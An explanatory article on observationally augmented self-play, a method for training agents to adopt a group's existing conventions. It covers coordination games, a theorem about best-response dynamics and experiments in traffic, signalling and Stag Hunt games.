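# Lerer and Peysakhovich on teaching agents a group's existing conventions

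## Why do agents trained by self-play fail to fit into an existing group?

Observationally augmented self-play (OSP) is a method for training an agent in simulation to follow the conventions of a group before joining it, such as which side of the road to drive on or what signals mean. Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich of Facebook AI Research introduced it in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, a 2019 paper for the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). They first posted it online in June 2018 as *Learning Social Conventions in Markov Games*, then revised it that year as *Learning Existing Social Conventions in Markov Games*. The group already has a convention, and the agent has to work out which one. The long-run aim is agents that fit in with people, but in the paper's experiments the group consists of other trained agents.

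### Policies, equilibria and conventions

A policy is a rule that determines what an agent does in each situation it can observe. Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. When several agents share an environment, each agent's reward also depends on the others' policies, so the best policy for one agent depends on them too. A best response is the policy that gets a player the most reward given what the others do. If every player's policy is a best response to the rest, the set of policies is a Nash equilibrium (below, simply an equilibrium), and no player can gain by changing only its own policy.

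In a coordination game, each participant does best by matching or fitting in with what the others do. *Multiagent Systems*, a standard textbook (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009), gives the example of two drivers who approach each other in a country without traffic rules and must each choose a side of the road independently. The first number in each cell is driver A's payoff and the second is driver B's.

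| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both drivers keeping left is an equilibrium, as is both keeping right, because a driver who switched alone would drop from 1 to 0. In a third equilibrium, both drivers toss a coin, but each earns only 0.5 on average. The payoffs in the table favour neither left nor right. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* lists Japan, the UK and Indonesia as driving on the left, and South Korea, France and the US on the right. Sweden switched sides in September 1967.

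The philosopher David Lewis based his 1969 account of convention on games of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out his definition. A regularity in a group's behaviour is a convention if everyone conforms to it, everyone expects the others to conform, and everyone has roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions. Each member must also prefer that everyone conform, provided that nearly everyone does. Finally, there must be a rival regularity that members would have preferred everyone to follow if nearly everyone had followed it. This last condition captures the arbitrariness of conventions. Lewis added that these facts must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

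Lerer and Peysakhovich keep only the core of this account. They define a convention as the equilibrium a group in fact follows, out of several possible ones in a coordination game. Their agents are neural networks, and the setup doesn't require them to hold beliefs about one another's beliefs. This thinner notion can reasonably be defended even for people. Binmore (2008), in *Do Conventions Need to Be Common Knowledge?*, argues that almost nothing can become common knowledge in a large society, so requiring it, as Lewis does, would make new conventions nearly impossible to establish. He prefers to explain conventions by trial-and-error adjustment, which also brings fish and insects to equilibria without any thought. This is much closer to how agents learn by reinforcement.

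The thinner notion includes some cases that Lewis's excludes. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can cooperate to catch a stag or each settle for a hare. A hare hunter earns the same whatever the other does, so he has no particular wish for the other to hunt hares too. For this reason, the philosopher Seumas Miller has argued that hare hunting cannot be a convention on Lewis's definition. Both hunting hares is still an equilibrium, so Lerer and Peysakhovich count it as a convention, and they use a version of the game as one of their three test environments.

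They also define what makes two conventions incompatible. Let $\pi$ be the policies that make up one convention and $\pi'$ the policies that make up another. The two are incompatible if there is no equilibrium when a player $i$ follows $\pi_i$ and everybody else follows $\pi'_{-i}$. Driving on the left and driving on the right are incompatible because if one driver keeps left while everybody else keeps right, somebody has a reason to change.

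### Self-play and the side of the road

Self-play is training in which an agent learns by playing with copies of itself or with agents that learn alongside it. Suppose two learners play the driving game many times, starting from policies close to a coin toss. If one keeps right with probability $p$, the other earns an average reward of $p$ by keeping right and $1-p$ by keeping left. Once $p$ exceeds one half, keeping right earns the second learner a higher reward, so it keeps right more often, which raises the first learner's reward for keeping right too. Eventually both keep right. If chance had pushed $p$ below one half early on, both would have ended up keeping left.

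By symmetry each outcome has a probability of one half. Either way the two learners finish with a payoff of 1 each, the highest in the table, and a designer watching the training scores would see no fault. Now move one of them to a country that already drives on the right. If its training ended on the right, it earns 1. If its training ended on the left, it earns 0. The expected payoff is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 1+\tfrac{1}{2}\times 0=0.5,$$

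which is exactly what an untrained agent would get by tossing a coin at each encounter. As far as the choice of side goes, the training has gained the agent nothing.

Choosing a side of the road is a mild case because there are only two options. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu et al., 2020), a later paper that Lerer and Peysakhovich co-wrote, describes a game in which two strangers each pick one of ten identical levers and earn a point only if they pick the same one. Agents trained together easily reach a payoff of 1, but strangers can expect only 0.1. The more interchangeable conventions a game has, the less a perfect training score predicts the score with a new partner.

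### Why the same training works for Go

Self-play has produced superhuman players of Go, chess and poker. These programs also play well against opponents they never trained with, because of a property of two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss.

In 1928, John von Neumann proved that each player in a finite two-player zero-sum game has a strategy that secures at least a certain average payoff, the value of the game, against any opponent. This is called a minimax (or maximin) strategy because it makes the worst case as good as possible. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The minimax strategy is to choose heads or tails at random with equal probability. Even an opponent who knows this can only break even on average.

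Every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game consists of minimax strategies, and it follows that different equilibria can be mixed without harm. A short argument shows why. Let $u(a,b)$ be the first player's payoff, which the second player tries to make small, and suppose that $(a,b)$ and $(a',b')$ are both equilibria. Then

$$u(a,b)\;\ge\;u(a',b)\;\ge\;u(a',b')\;\ge\;u(a,b')\;\ge\;u(a,b).$$

The first step holds because $a$ is a best response to $b$. The second holds because $b'$ is the second player's best response to $a'$, so any other reply, including $b$, leaves the first player at least as well off. The third and fourth steps hold for the same two reasons. Since the chain starts and ends with the same number, all its terms are equal. A player who learned $a$ in one training run can therefore meet an opponent who learned $b'$ in another and get the same payoff as against its original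 training partner. Binmore remarks that it does not matter how one chooses among equilibria in these games, and suggests that this may be why game theorists took so long to notice that conventions are unavoidable in other games.

For the two drivers, interchangeability fails at the second step of the same chain. If $(a,b)$ is both keeping left and $(a',b')$ is both keeping right, that step requires A to do at least as well keeping right when B keeps left as when B keeps right. But A gets 0 when B keeps left and 1 when B keeps right. The step depends on B's best response being bad for A, and in a coordination game B's best response is good for A.

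The guarantee holds only if self-play converges to an equilibrium, which it does not always do, and only if the game has exactly two players. Shoham and Leyton-Brown point out that anyone can make any game zero-sum by adding a dummy player who takes no meaningful action and absorbs the surplus. Adding one to the driving game produces a three-player zero-sum game in which the two drivers can still crash.

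Cooperative games have their own safeguard, but it works only if agents keep the partners they trained with. Lerer and Peysakhovich note that research on cooperative multi-agent learning usually assumes they will. Under that assumption, agents whose training converges receive the payoff of whatever equilibrium they reached, so it doesn't matter which of several equally good conventions they learned. Neither safeguard applies when the partners are strangers with their own convention.

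Agents trained by self-play can score far lower with unfamiliar partners than with their own. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents to play Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25 in which players see everyone's cards except their own and share information through a limited supply of hints. All twelve were trained with the same self-play method, and only the network architecture and random seed varied. An agent averaged 23.97 with its training partner but 2.52 with another of the twelve. The agents had invented private codes. One used a hint about a particular colour to signal discarding the first card, while another took the same hint to mean playing the second. The size of the gap depends much on the details of training. When the agents also had to learn to predict whether a card was playable, the average score between agents trained separately rose to 17.65, still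 well short of the 24.09 they scored with their own partners.

Large language models have the same problem. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) tested them on Cat and Dog, a small signalling game with a safe move that guarantees a reward of 5. Google's Gemini 3 Pro consistently used a switched-on light to mean "cat". This worked when it played with itself but went badly with other agents, and the average reward between different agents was well below 5. In its reasoning, the model described any such code as arbitrary, then adopted one anyway and called it "natural".

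### Copying the group, or training with many partners

A newcomer could in principle learn the convention after joining the group, but this is impractical because deep reinforcement learning typically needs orders of magnitude more experience than a person does. Designers train agents in simulation for the same reason. A self-driving car, for example, cannot learn which side of the road to use through thousands of collisions. The agent therefore has to get the convention right before it joins, and there are two fairly obvious ways to attempt this.

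One way to fit an agent to a group is to record the group and copy it. Behavioural cloning does this by using supervised learning to fit a policy that reproduces the recorded actions. It can work well with enough recordings, but with only a few it usually fails, because the policy has to cover every situation the agent may meet and the recordings cover a handful. Twenty snapshots of traffic may show that cars keep right, but they contain very little about what to do when another car cuts across a junction the agent must cross to reach its destination. Cloning also ignores the game's rewards, so the agent can't fill these gaps by working out that it should avoid collisions. In the paper's experiments, the amounts of data that were enough for OSP were too small for cloning in every role but the simplest.

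The other is to train against many different partners. Lerer and Peysakhovich discuss a 2017 proposal by Marc Lanctot and colleagues, who had found that agents trained together overfit to one another's habits and suggested learning a single best response to a mixture of policies. This makes an agent more robust to odd or clumsy partners, but it cannot teach the agent which side of the road to drive on. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the training partners keep right. Keeping right then earns $q$ and keeping left earns $1-q$. With an even mixture, both earn 0.5 and the agent has no reason to prefer either. With $q=0.7$, it learns to keep right, and in a country that drives on the left it earns 0. The mixture reflects the designer's choice of partners, not the country's convention. Hu and colleagues trained a population of agents in Hanabi, found that this did not produce agents that played well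 with strangers, and concluded that they should have expected this, since the method necessarily fails in the lever game.

An agent with a memory, trained with varied partners, could learn several conventions, watch its new partner for a while, and switch to the one that fits. Research on "ad hoc teamwork" pursues this idea, which is reasonable when the interaction is long and early mistakes do little harm. In driving, however, the first mistake may be fatal. The training partners must also collectively cover the group's actual convention, which is difficult to ensure for a language with thousands of possible codes. Lerer and Peysakhovich set this approach aside by considering only policies that respond to the current observation, without memory of what came before.

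### A few observations and one assumption

Lerer and Peysakhovich base their proposal on the newcomer usually knowing more than a few recorded actions. It has a simulator, so it knows the game, including the rewards. It can also assume that the group has settled into a stable convention, meaning that its members are playing some equilibrium.

Suppose a driver meets 100 kinds of situation and must choose left or right in each, which gives $2^{100}$ possible policies. Five observations, each from a different kind of situation, settle five of the choices and leave $2^{95}$ policies that fit the data equally well, so an agent can't learn the group's policy from them by copying alone. But suppose the roads connect so that the only equilibria are everyone always driving on the left and everyone always driving on the right. An agent that assumes the group is playing an equilibrium can then learn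 all 100 choices from one observation of one car. Without that observation, it would still have to guess between the two sides.

Assuming that the group is at an equilibrium does not always help this much. If the 100 situations were independent, each with its own convention, every combination of lefts and rights would be an equilibrium, and seeing a car in one situation would not help predict which side cars take in another. The assumption helps most when the parts of a convention depend on one another. It can also be wrong, for instance if the observer sees the group partway through a change of rules.

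In a small game, the agent could list all the equilibria and pick the one that best fits the observations. Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that this quickly becomes intractable as games grow, so they use self-play to search for an equilibrium and add a training term that rewards agreement with the recorded actions. The agent learns to drive in the simulator, and the few observations make it more likely to settle on the side of the road that the group already uses.

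## How does observationally augmented self-play work, and what is proved about it?

Lerer and Peysakhovich first proved a theorem about a simple learning rule that uses the observations only to choose where learning starts. They then built a version for neural networks that uses the observations throughout training. They ran their experiments only with this second version, which the theorem does not cover.

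### The problem in symbols

The setting is a partially observed Markov game, which moves through a series of states, such as the positions of all the cars on a map. At each step, every player sees part of the current state and picks an action, and the state and actions together determine the rewards and the next state. A player's value is its expected total reward, where a reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$ and $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. In the paper's definition of equilibrium, each policy must be a best response from every state the game could be in, including states that play never reaches.

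The group follows some equilibrium $\pi^{test}$. The newcomer will take over the role of one player $i$, and needs a best response to the policies of the others, $\pi^{test}_{-i}$. It has the simulator and a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of state-action pairs, each recording a state and what one member of the group did in it. Ideally, it would pick the equilibrium that best fits the data:

$$\pi^*\in\arg\max_{\pi\in E}\;\sum_{j=1}^{N}\;\sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}_j}\log\pi_j(a\mid s).$$

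Here $E$ is the set of equilibria, $N$ is the number of players, $\mathcal{D}_j$ is the part of the data that records player $j$'s role, and $\pi_j(a\mid s)$ is the probability that $j$'s policy assigns to action $a$ in state $s$. The double sum is the log-likelihood of the data, which is higher when the policies make the recorded actions more probable. A set of policies belongs to $E$ if every $\pi_j$ is in $BR(\pi_{-j})$, the set of best responses to the other players' policies.

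Lerer and Peysakhovich call this problem intractable without giving a proof, but an older result supports them. In *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2002) proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a game has any equilibrium in which player 1 sometimes takes a given action $x$, even for symmetric two-player games. A fast general method for deciding this would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows one. Now suppose the dataset contains a single observation, of player 1 taking $x$. The log-likelihood is minus infinity unless some equilibrium gives $x$ a positive probability, so solving the formula would also answer Conitzer and Sandholm's question. Unless P = NP, this worst-case result rules out a fast method that works for every game.

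### Learning by best responses

The simple learning rule is called best-response dynamics. Two players start with arbitrary policies and take turns replacing their own policy with a best response to the other's current policy, using a fixed rule to break ties. If neither policy changes any more, the players have reached an equilibrium. The basin of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting policies that lead to it.

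If the designer used the data by holding the agents to the observed actions on every turn, training could reach an outcome that matches the data but is not an equilibrium of the real game. Lerer and Peysakhovich give a small example. Five agents each choose A or B, and each earns one point for every other agent that chose the same. The only equilibria in pure choices are all A and all B. Suppose the group's convention is A, and the designer has observed one member choosing A and fixes that agent's action. Training can then settle with the fixed agent on A and the other four on B. None of the four has a reason to switch, because each earns 3 points and would earn only 1 by choosing A. The fixed agent earns nothing and would earn 4 by switching to B, but it isn't allowed to.

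Researchers had met a similar problem with reward shaping, which gives a learner extra rewards to guide it. Poorly chosen rewards can teach it to go round in circles collecting them. The standard remedy is to assign each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and give a bonus of $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over an endless run the discounted bonuses cancel, apart from a term $-\Phi(s_0)$ that depends only on the starting state, so they do not change how policies rank. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that such bonuses have the same effect as changing the learner's initial estimates of how good its actions are. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended this to several learners. They proved that the bonuses leave a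 game's Nash equilibria unchanged, but found in experiments that they can still change which policies the agents learn.

Lerer and Peysakhovich wanted that combination, so they put the data into the starting point. In *observationally initialised* best-response dynamics, each player begins with a random policy, overwrites it with the observed action in every state that appears in the data, and can then change any action. The shaping results are more of an analogy than a proof here, because a potential raises all the actions in a state equally, while an observation favours one of them. Even without those results, the method cannot create a false equilibrium, because choosing where learning starts does not change any rewards. In the five-agent game, if the other four start on B, the observed agent starts on A and soon switches to B. The group then settles on the wrong convention, but that convention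 is a real equilibrium.

### The theorem

In some games, starting closer to the group's convention might not help, because a partner who partly follows the convention could provoke a response that leads away from it. The theorem assumes a condition that rules this out, and stating that condition requires a definition of "closer".

Let $A$ be a target policy. A policy $\pi$ is weakly closer to $A$ than $\pi'$, written $\pi\succsim_A\pi'$, if in every state either $\pi(s)=\pi'(s)$ or $\pi(s)=A(s)$. That is, $\pi$ is $\pi'$ with some of its actions (possibly none) replaced by those of $A$. Many pairs of policies are not comparable in this way. For example, if one policy agrees with $A$ only in the first state and another only in the second, neither is closer to $A$.

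A two-player game has *Markov strategic complements* if, for every equilibrium $A=(A_1,A_2)$,

$$\pi_i\succsim_{A_i}\pi_i'\quad\text{implies}\quad BR(\pi_i)\succsim_{A_{-i}}BR(\pi_i').$$

In a game with strategic complements, when one player moves towards a convention, the other's best response moves towards it too, or at least not away. The term comes from economics, where two firms' decisions are strategic complements if more output by one makes it profitable for the other to produce more. For example, if a car maker produces more cars, demand for car-washing materials rises, and a firm that sells them produces more as well.

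Write $\Pi^A$ for the basin of attraction of $A$ under ordinary best-response dynamics, and $\bar\Pi^A(\mathcal{D}_A)$ for its basin when learning starts from a dataset $\mathcal{D}_A$ drawn from $A$. Theorem 1 applies to games with Markov strategic complements in which best-response dynamics always converge. It has two parts. For every such dataset,

$$\Pi^A\subseteq\bar\Pi^A(\mathcal{D}_A),$$

so correct observations never shrink the basin. There is also at least one state-action pair whose presence in the data makes the basin strictly larger.

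The proof that the basin never shrinks starts with a policy $\pi$ from which learning reaches $A$ after $k$ best responses. Overwriting part of $\pi$ with the observed actions gives a policy $\bar\pi$. The observed actions all come from $A$, so $\bar\pi\succsim_A\pi$. By strategic complements, the best response to $\bar\pi$ is weakly closer to $A$ than the best response to $\pi$, and the same holds after every further best response. After $k$ best responses, the process that started from $\pi$ has reached $A$, so the process that started from $\bar\pi$ has reached a policy weakly closer to $A$ than $A$ itself, which can only be $A$.

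The proof of the strict increase starts with a policy outside the basin, which exists because the game has another equilibrium. The proof then changes the policy's action to that of $A$, one state at a time. The policy ends up as $A$, which is inside the basin, so the change at some state $s^*$ must move it from outside the basin to inside. The policy just before that change is outside the basin, but if the data include the group's action at $s^*$, initialisation makes the change and learning reaches $A$. Any further observations only bring the policy closer to $A$, which the first part of the proof shows does no harm.

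The assumption that learning converges is restrictive. In Matching Pennies, for example, two players who take turns best-responding never settle. Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026), in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, studied two-player games with random payoffs and $n$ actions per player. When the two players' payoffs are independent, the longest cycle typically grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. When both players always receive the same payoff, play always ends at an equilibrium, because every change of action raises the shared payoff and this can't go on indefinitely. These shared-payoff games have $n^2/(2n-1)$ pure equilibria on average, by a formula the paper takes from earlier work. That is about five when $n=10$, compared with one when payoffs are independent. Shared payoffs therefore make convergence more certain but also make it harder to guess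 which convention a group has adopted.

### A worked example with three places

The following illustrative example is not from the paper. Two drivers each choose left (L) or right (R) at three places along a road. A driver earns 1 for every place where the two choices match and loses 2 each time it switches sides between one place and the next. Against a partner who plays LLR, keeping left throughout earns 2, while copying the partner earns $3-2=1$. Whatever the partner plays, a driver who switches sides earns at most 1, and a driver who stays on the partner's majority side earns at least 2. The best response is therefore always to take the partner's majority side everywhere, so the only pure equilibria are all left and all right.

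The group drives on the left. A driver's starting policy is a list of three choices, each left or right, so there are eight possible policies. With no data, the four with mostly lefts end at all left, and the other four end at all right. The table shows how observations change the four that would otherwise fail. Each cell gives the policy after observed choices replace the corresponding starting choices, followed by the side on which learning ends.

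| Starting policy | No data | Place 1 observed | Places 1 and 2 observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | RRR, right | LRR, right | LLR, left |
| RRL | RRL, right | LRL, left | LLL, left |
| RLR | RLR, right | LLR, left | LLR, left |
| LRR | LRR, right | LRR, right | LLR, left |

The group's convention is reached from 4 of the 8 starting policies with no data, from 6 after one observation, and from all 8 after two. Nobody has observed the third place, and the agent still learns to keep left there. (The example treats each driver as choosing a whole policy at once. In a strict Markov game, the side a driver is already on would be part of the state.)

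The theorem does not determine how much an observation helps. If changing sides carried no penalty, the best response would be to copy the partner at each place separately, and all eight policies would be possible conventions. The game would still have Markov strategic complements, but only 1 starting policy would lead to all left with no data, 2 after one observation and 4 after two, because each observation fixes the policy only at the place it covers.

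The observations also have to reflect the group's convention. If the one recorded driver in the original example had strayed to the right by mistake, the agent would reach the convention from only 2 starting policies, which is worse than having no data.

### The version for neural networks

In the three-place example, a designer can set the policy at one place without changing the others. This isn't possible with a neural network, because all its outputs depend on the same parameters. Training it on a few observed actions before self-play changes its behaviour elsewhere in unpredictable ways. Lerer and Peysakhovich argue that the network can be expected to generalise from the data only once it has learned the regularities of the game, which takes some play. They therefore keep using the data during training.

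Each agent $i$ in the simulation adjusts its network's parameters to increase

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_{i,t}\Big]}_{\text{reward from self-play}}+\;\lambda\underbrace{\sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}_i}\log\pi_i(a\mid s)}_{\text{agreement with the data}},$$

where $r_{i,t}$ is its reward at step $t$ and the number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the data. (The paper writes this as a loss, which training minimises, but puts a plus sign before the agreement term. Taken literally, that would train agents away from the observed actions, so it is evidently a slip.) The logarithm makes the pull strongest where the agent disagrees most with the group. If the policy gives an observed action a probability of 0.01, the term contributes $-4.6$, and if it gives it 0.99, the contribution is only $-0.01$.

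Every agent in the simulation trains on the data for its own role, so the newcomer's practice partners also move towards the group's convention. After training, the designer discards the partners and puts the newcomer into the real group.

The reward part uses A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), a policy-gradient method, which makes actions more probable when they lead to more reward than expected. A3C runs many copies of the game in parallel and uses a second network output to estimate the expected reward. Lerer and Peysakhovich ran it on 40 threads. They set $\lambda=1$ and used minibatches of 20 observed pairs for the agreement part.

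### Does the theorem cover the method?

The theoretical argument does not strictly apply to observationally augmented self-play (OSP). Tucker, Zhou and Shah (2020), whose follow-up paper *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* adds another training signal to OSP, point out that the argument holds when the data affect only the initialisation, whereas OSP interleaves supervised training throughout. This brings back the danger from the five-agent game, because a permanent reward for agreeing with the data changes what the agents are optimising and can create equilibria that the real game lacks.

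The two-driver game, with a payoff of 1 for matching and 0 otherwise, is simple enough to show how. Suppose both learners keep left with probability $p$, and the data for each role contain one driver keeping left. A small increase in a learner's own probability of keeping left changes its objective at the rate

$$2p-1+\frac{\lambda}{p},$$

where $2p-1$ comes from the game and $\lambda/p$ from the data. Ordinary self-play needs a start above $p=0.5$ to end on the left. With $\lambda=0.1$, any start above about 0.36 is enough, so the basin has grown, much as in the theorem. But learners that start below 0.36 now get stuck at about 0.14, where they mostly keep right and keep left about one time in seven. No such equilibrium exists in the real game. Once $\lambda$ exceeds $1/8$, the rate is positive for every $p$ and the learners end up on the left from any start.

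Lerer and Peysakhovich recognise the danger and point out that a designer can shrink $\lambda$ towards zero during training, so that the agents finish by optimising the real game. In the two-driver example this removes the false equilibrium, but learners stuck at 0.14 would then slide to keeping right all the time. Starting with a large $\lambda$ and shrinking it later would avoid both problems. They also report that with $\lambda$ fixed, their agents still learned policies that fitted the group, which suggests that any false equilibria had small basins of attraction. This is reasonable evidence for the games they tried, but the right $\lambda$ depends on the size of the rewards, so a value that is harmless in one game may not be in another.

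Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020) provide independent evidence that using the data only at the start would have worked less well. In *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, they trained pairs of agents to communicate in a given language, using a limited set of examples along with self-play. In their harder game, a speaker described a photograph in English and a listener had to pick it out from ten. Training on the examples first and then switching entirely to self-play did much worse than schedules that kept returning to the examples. Most rounds of self-play made the agents worse at English, but the next round of supervised training more than made up for it. They caution that the differences between schedules were fairly small overall and that the ranking may not hold in other domains.

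They also tested the reverse order, in which agents invent a language by self-play and only then learn from the examples. In a small game with ten words for ten types of object, these agents corrected the words that appeared in the examples but kept the rest of their invented language, so two words could end up with the same meaning. Agents that saw the examples first used self-play to find sensible meanings for the remaining words.

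The theorem also assumes two players, pure policies and exact best responses, whereas OSP trains networks by small, noisy steps and the paper's traffic game has ten players. The theorem's strategic complements condition can fail even in very simple communication. Suppose a speaker sees a colour and sends a symbol, and a listener guesses the colour. In the group's code, *a* means red, *b* means green and *c* means blue. A speaker in training sends *a* for both green and blue and *b* for red, and blue comes up more often than green. The listener's best response to *a* is to guess blue. If the speaker moves closer to the group's code by sending *c* for blue, *a* always means green, so the listener's best response to *a* changes to green. The group's listener would guess red. The new response is neither the old one nor the group's, which the definition of strategic complements does not allow.

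One of the paper's three test environments is a more elaborate game of this type, so the theorem probably does not apply to it. Observations may still help there, since strategic complements are a sufficient condition but not a necessary one. That can only be determined by experiment.

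## What did the three experiments find?

In three simulated games, newcomers trained with observationally augmented self-play (OSP) usually learned the convention of the group they were about to join. In each game, Lerer and Peysakhovich first trained agents to serve as the existing group. They recorded the group members' actions at regular intervals, gave the recordings to a newcomer that trained separately, then put the newcomer in the group and measured its reward. The experiments used no human partners or recordings of human play.

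For comparison, Lerer and Peysakhovich trained some newcomers by self-play alone and others by behavioural cloning on the same recordings. They used the reward of agents that had trained together as a rough estimate of what a newcomer with the right convention could earn. They published the scores as plots, not tables.

### Traffic

Ten agents start at random points on the edge of a grid, and at every step each moves in one of four directions or stands still. An agent gets a reward of 1 when it reaches its goal, and is then given a new one. It loses 5 for hitting another agent and 0.1 for hitting a wall. It sees the direction and distance of its goal and any agents close by. Training lasted 800,000 episodes. Lerer and Peysakhovich had to raise the collision penalty gradually over the first 400,000, because otherwise agents got stuck never moving.

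Lerer and Peysakhovich repeated the training 20 times. Some groups ended up driving on the left and others on the right, although the rewards favoured neither side. They then moved single agents from one group into another. An agent did well among drivers who kept to the same side as it did and badly among those who kept to the other. The plot's colour scale runs from 0 down to −30, the penalty for six collisions.

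With OSP, 20 observations (two for each of the ten agents) were enough to guide the newcomer to the right side of the road, and its reward approached that of agents trained together. Cloning did not produce a competent driver with any amount of data plotted, up to 128 observations per agent. The cloned drivers scored so poorly that their reward axis extends to −200, the penalty for 40 collisions, whereas the axis for OSP stops at about −10.

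Twenty observations is very little data for learning to drive, but the newcomer only needed them to choose between two conventions. The traffic result is therefore good evidence that self-play can teach the driving skills that the recordings don't, but weaker evidence about how much data OSP needs when there are many conventions.

Clashing conventions do not arise in every traffic simulator. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), drivers from five independent training runs, adapted from Boston to Singapore, succeeded about as often with one another as with copies of themselves. One possible reason is that a map of a real city already determines which lane a car should use, while the agents in the 2019 grid saw only their goals and their neighbours. A designer can check for the problem with little effort by pairing agents from separate runs before collecting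 any observations.

### Language

The second game has far more conventions. A speaker knows which of three coloured landmarks is the goal, and a listener has to travel there without knowing which it is. The speaker can send any of 20 symbols, and both agents' reward falls with the listener's distance from the goal. A working code needs a different symbol for each landmark, so there are at least

$$20\times 19\times 18=6{,}840$$

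possible codes. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained 135 replicates in total. Speakers and listeners that had trained separately could not communicate and earned little.

Cloning worked well enough for the speaker, because the speaker's whole policy is which symbol to send for red, green and blue, and a clone can learn all of it once the recordings include each colour. If every observation came from a separate episode with a random goal, 8 observations would include all three colours 88% of the time, and 16 would do so more than 99% of the time. Knowing that the group is at an equilibrium helps very little, because knowing the symbol for red rules out only one of the 20 candidates for green.

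The listener's job is much harder to copy. The listener has to steer towards the right landmark from any position and for any arrangement of landmarks, and a few recorded moves cover almost none of these situations. With fewer than 1,024 observations per agent, the cloned listener's reward was below −150, the bottom of the plot. OSP reached high rewards with relatively few observations. Much of the gain probably came from the practice speaker, which also learns from the recordings. Once the speaker uses the group's symbols, the listener can learn by trial and error where to go for each one. The observations therefore helped even though the paper's theorem probably does not apply to this game.

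### Stag Hunt

In the first two games one convention is as good as another, and self-play reaches the group's convention at least some of the time. The Stag Hunt has a good convention that self-play hardly ever finds. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, explained why with a one-move version. Suppose that hunting together pays 2 each, foraging pays 1 whatever the other player does, and hunting alone pays $g$, which is less than 1. A player who expects the other to hunt with probability $p$ does better by hunting only if

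$$2p+(1-p)g>1,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{1-g}{2-g}.$$

If the payoff for hunting alone is 0, the threshold is one half. If it is −4, the threshold is five sixths, so a player with even moderate doubts that the other will hunt will forage. That gives the other player more reason to forage too. Lowering the payoff for hunting alone therefore shrinks the basin of attraction of joint hunting.

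The experiment used a longer version on an 8 × 8 grid with two plants and a stag. Stepping on a plant earns 1. If both agents step on the stag at the same moment, each earns 5, but an agent that gets there alone earns nothing. Plants and stags reappear elsewhere after an agent steps on them, and a game lasts 100 rounds. Although a failed hunt wastes only time, untrained agents seldom reach the stag together, so early in training they can expect to earn more from plants.

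Ordinary self-play did not produce joint hunting in any replicate, so Lerer and Peysakhovich had no group of hunters for the newcomer to join. They created one by changing the rewards so that plants were worth nothing and catching a stag alone was worth 0.1. Agents trained with these rewards hunted together in 40 replicates. The newcomers then trained with the original rewards, using recordings of the hunters.

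With moderate amounts of data, OSP newcomers often learned to hunt, and at best they earned almost as much as two hunters that had trained together. The plot covers up to 2,048 observations per agent, a much wider range than in the traffic experiment. Cloning was again insufficient. OSP newcomers also earned more than pairs of agents trained together by ordinary self-play, because those pairs only foraged.

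OSP did better in that last comparison because the recordings showed the newcomer a convention that self-play had missed. Given recordings of foragers, OSP would have pushed it towards foraging, so the result doesn't show that OSP is generally better at finding good conventions. Peysakhovich and Lerer's 2017 paper deals with the different task of improving a group's convention while its members are still learning. They rewarded an agent partly for its partner's success, and proved for the one-move game that this enlarges the basin of attraction of joint hunting, even if only one of the two players has the modified reward.

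The artificial hunters also complicate the test slightly, because they learned under different rewards and may not have been in exact equilibrium in the original game. For example, a hunter that had learned that plants are worthless might walk past one it could have collected on the way. OSP worked despite any discrepancy, though Lerer and Peysakhovich did not measure it.

### Adding actions without their situations

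Tucker and colleagues were the first to directly compare OSP with a method designed to improve on it. OSP needs paired data (situations together with the actions taken in them), which can be hard to collect. For example, anyone at the roadside can see what a car did, but to record the driver's situation fully, an observer would need to know everything the driver saw and took into account. So Tucker and colleagues added unpaired data, which consist of actions alone.

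Their method, adversarial self-play (ASP), keeps OSP's two training terms and adds a third. A second network, the adversary, learns to distinguish the group's recorded actions from the newcomer's, and the newcomer gets a higher score when the adversary cannot tell them apart. This pushes the newcomer to take each action about as often as the group does.

The three-colour language game shows what unpaired data can add, although Tucker and colleagues did not use that exact game. Suppose the newcomer learns from unpaired data which three of the 20 symbols the speaker uses. Then only $3\times2\times1=6$ ways of assigning those symbols to the colours remain. The table shows how many codes still fit after the newcomer sees pairs for different colours.

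| Colours with a paired example | Codes left, pairs only | Codes left, pairs and unpaired symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,840 | 6 |
| 1 | 342 | 2 |
| 2 | 18 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

Unpaired data eliminate nearly all the codes but cannot identify the right one alone. With two pairs they settle the matter, and with three they are no longer needed. Tucker and colleagues found a similar pattern in their experiments, which again used trained agents as partners:

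- **Guiding a partner to a target (30 trials).** A speaker saw where its partner was and sent it a list of 128 numbers, and the partner chose a move. The newcomers had between 0 and 6 paired examples, and ASP also had 4,096 unpaired messages. ASP did significantly better than OSP and cloning with two, three or four pairs. With none or one, the adversary could not settle which message belonged to which position.
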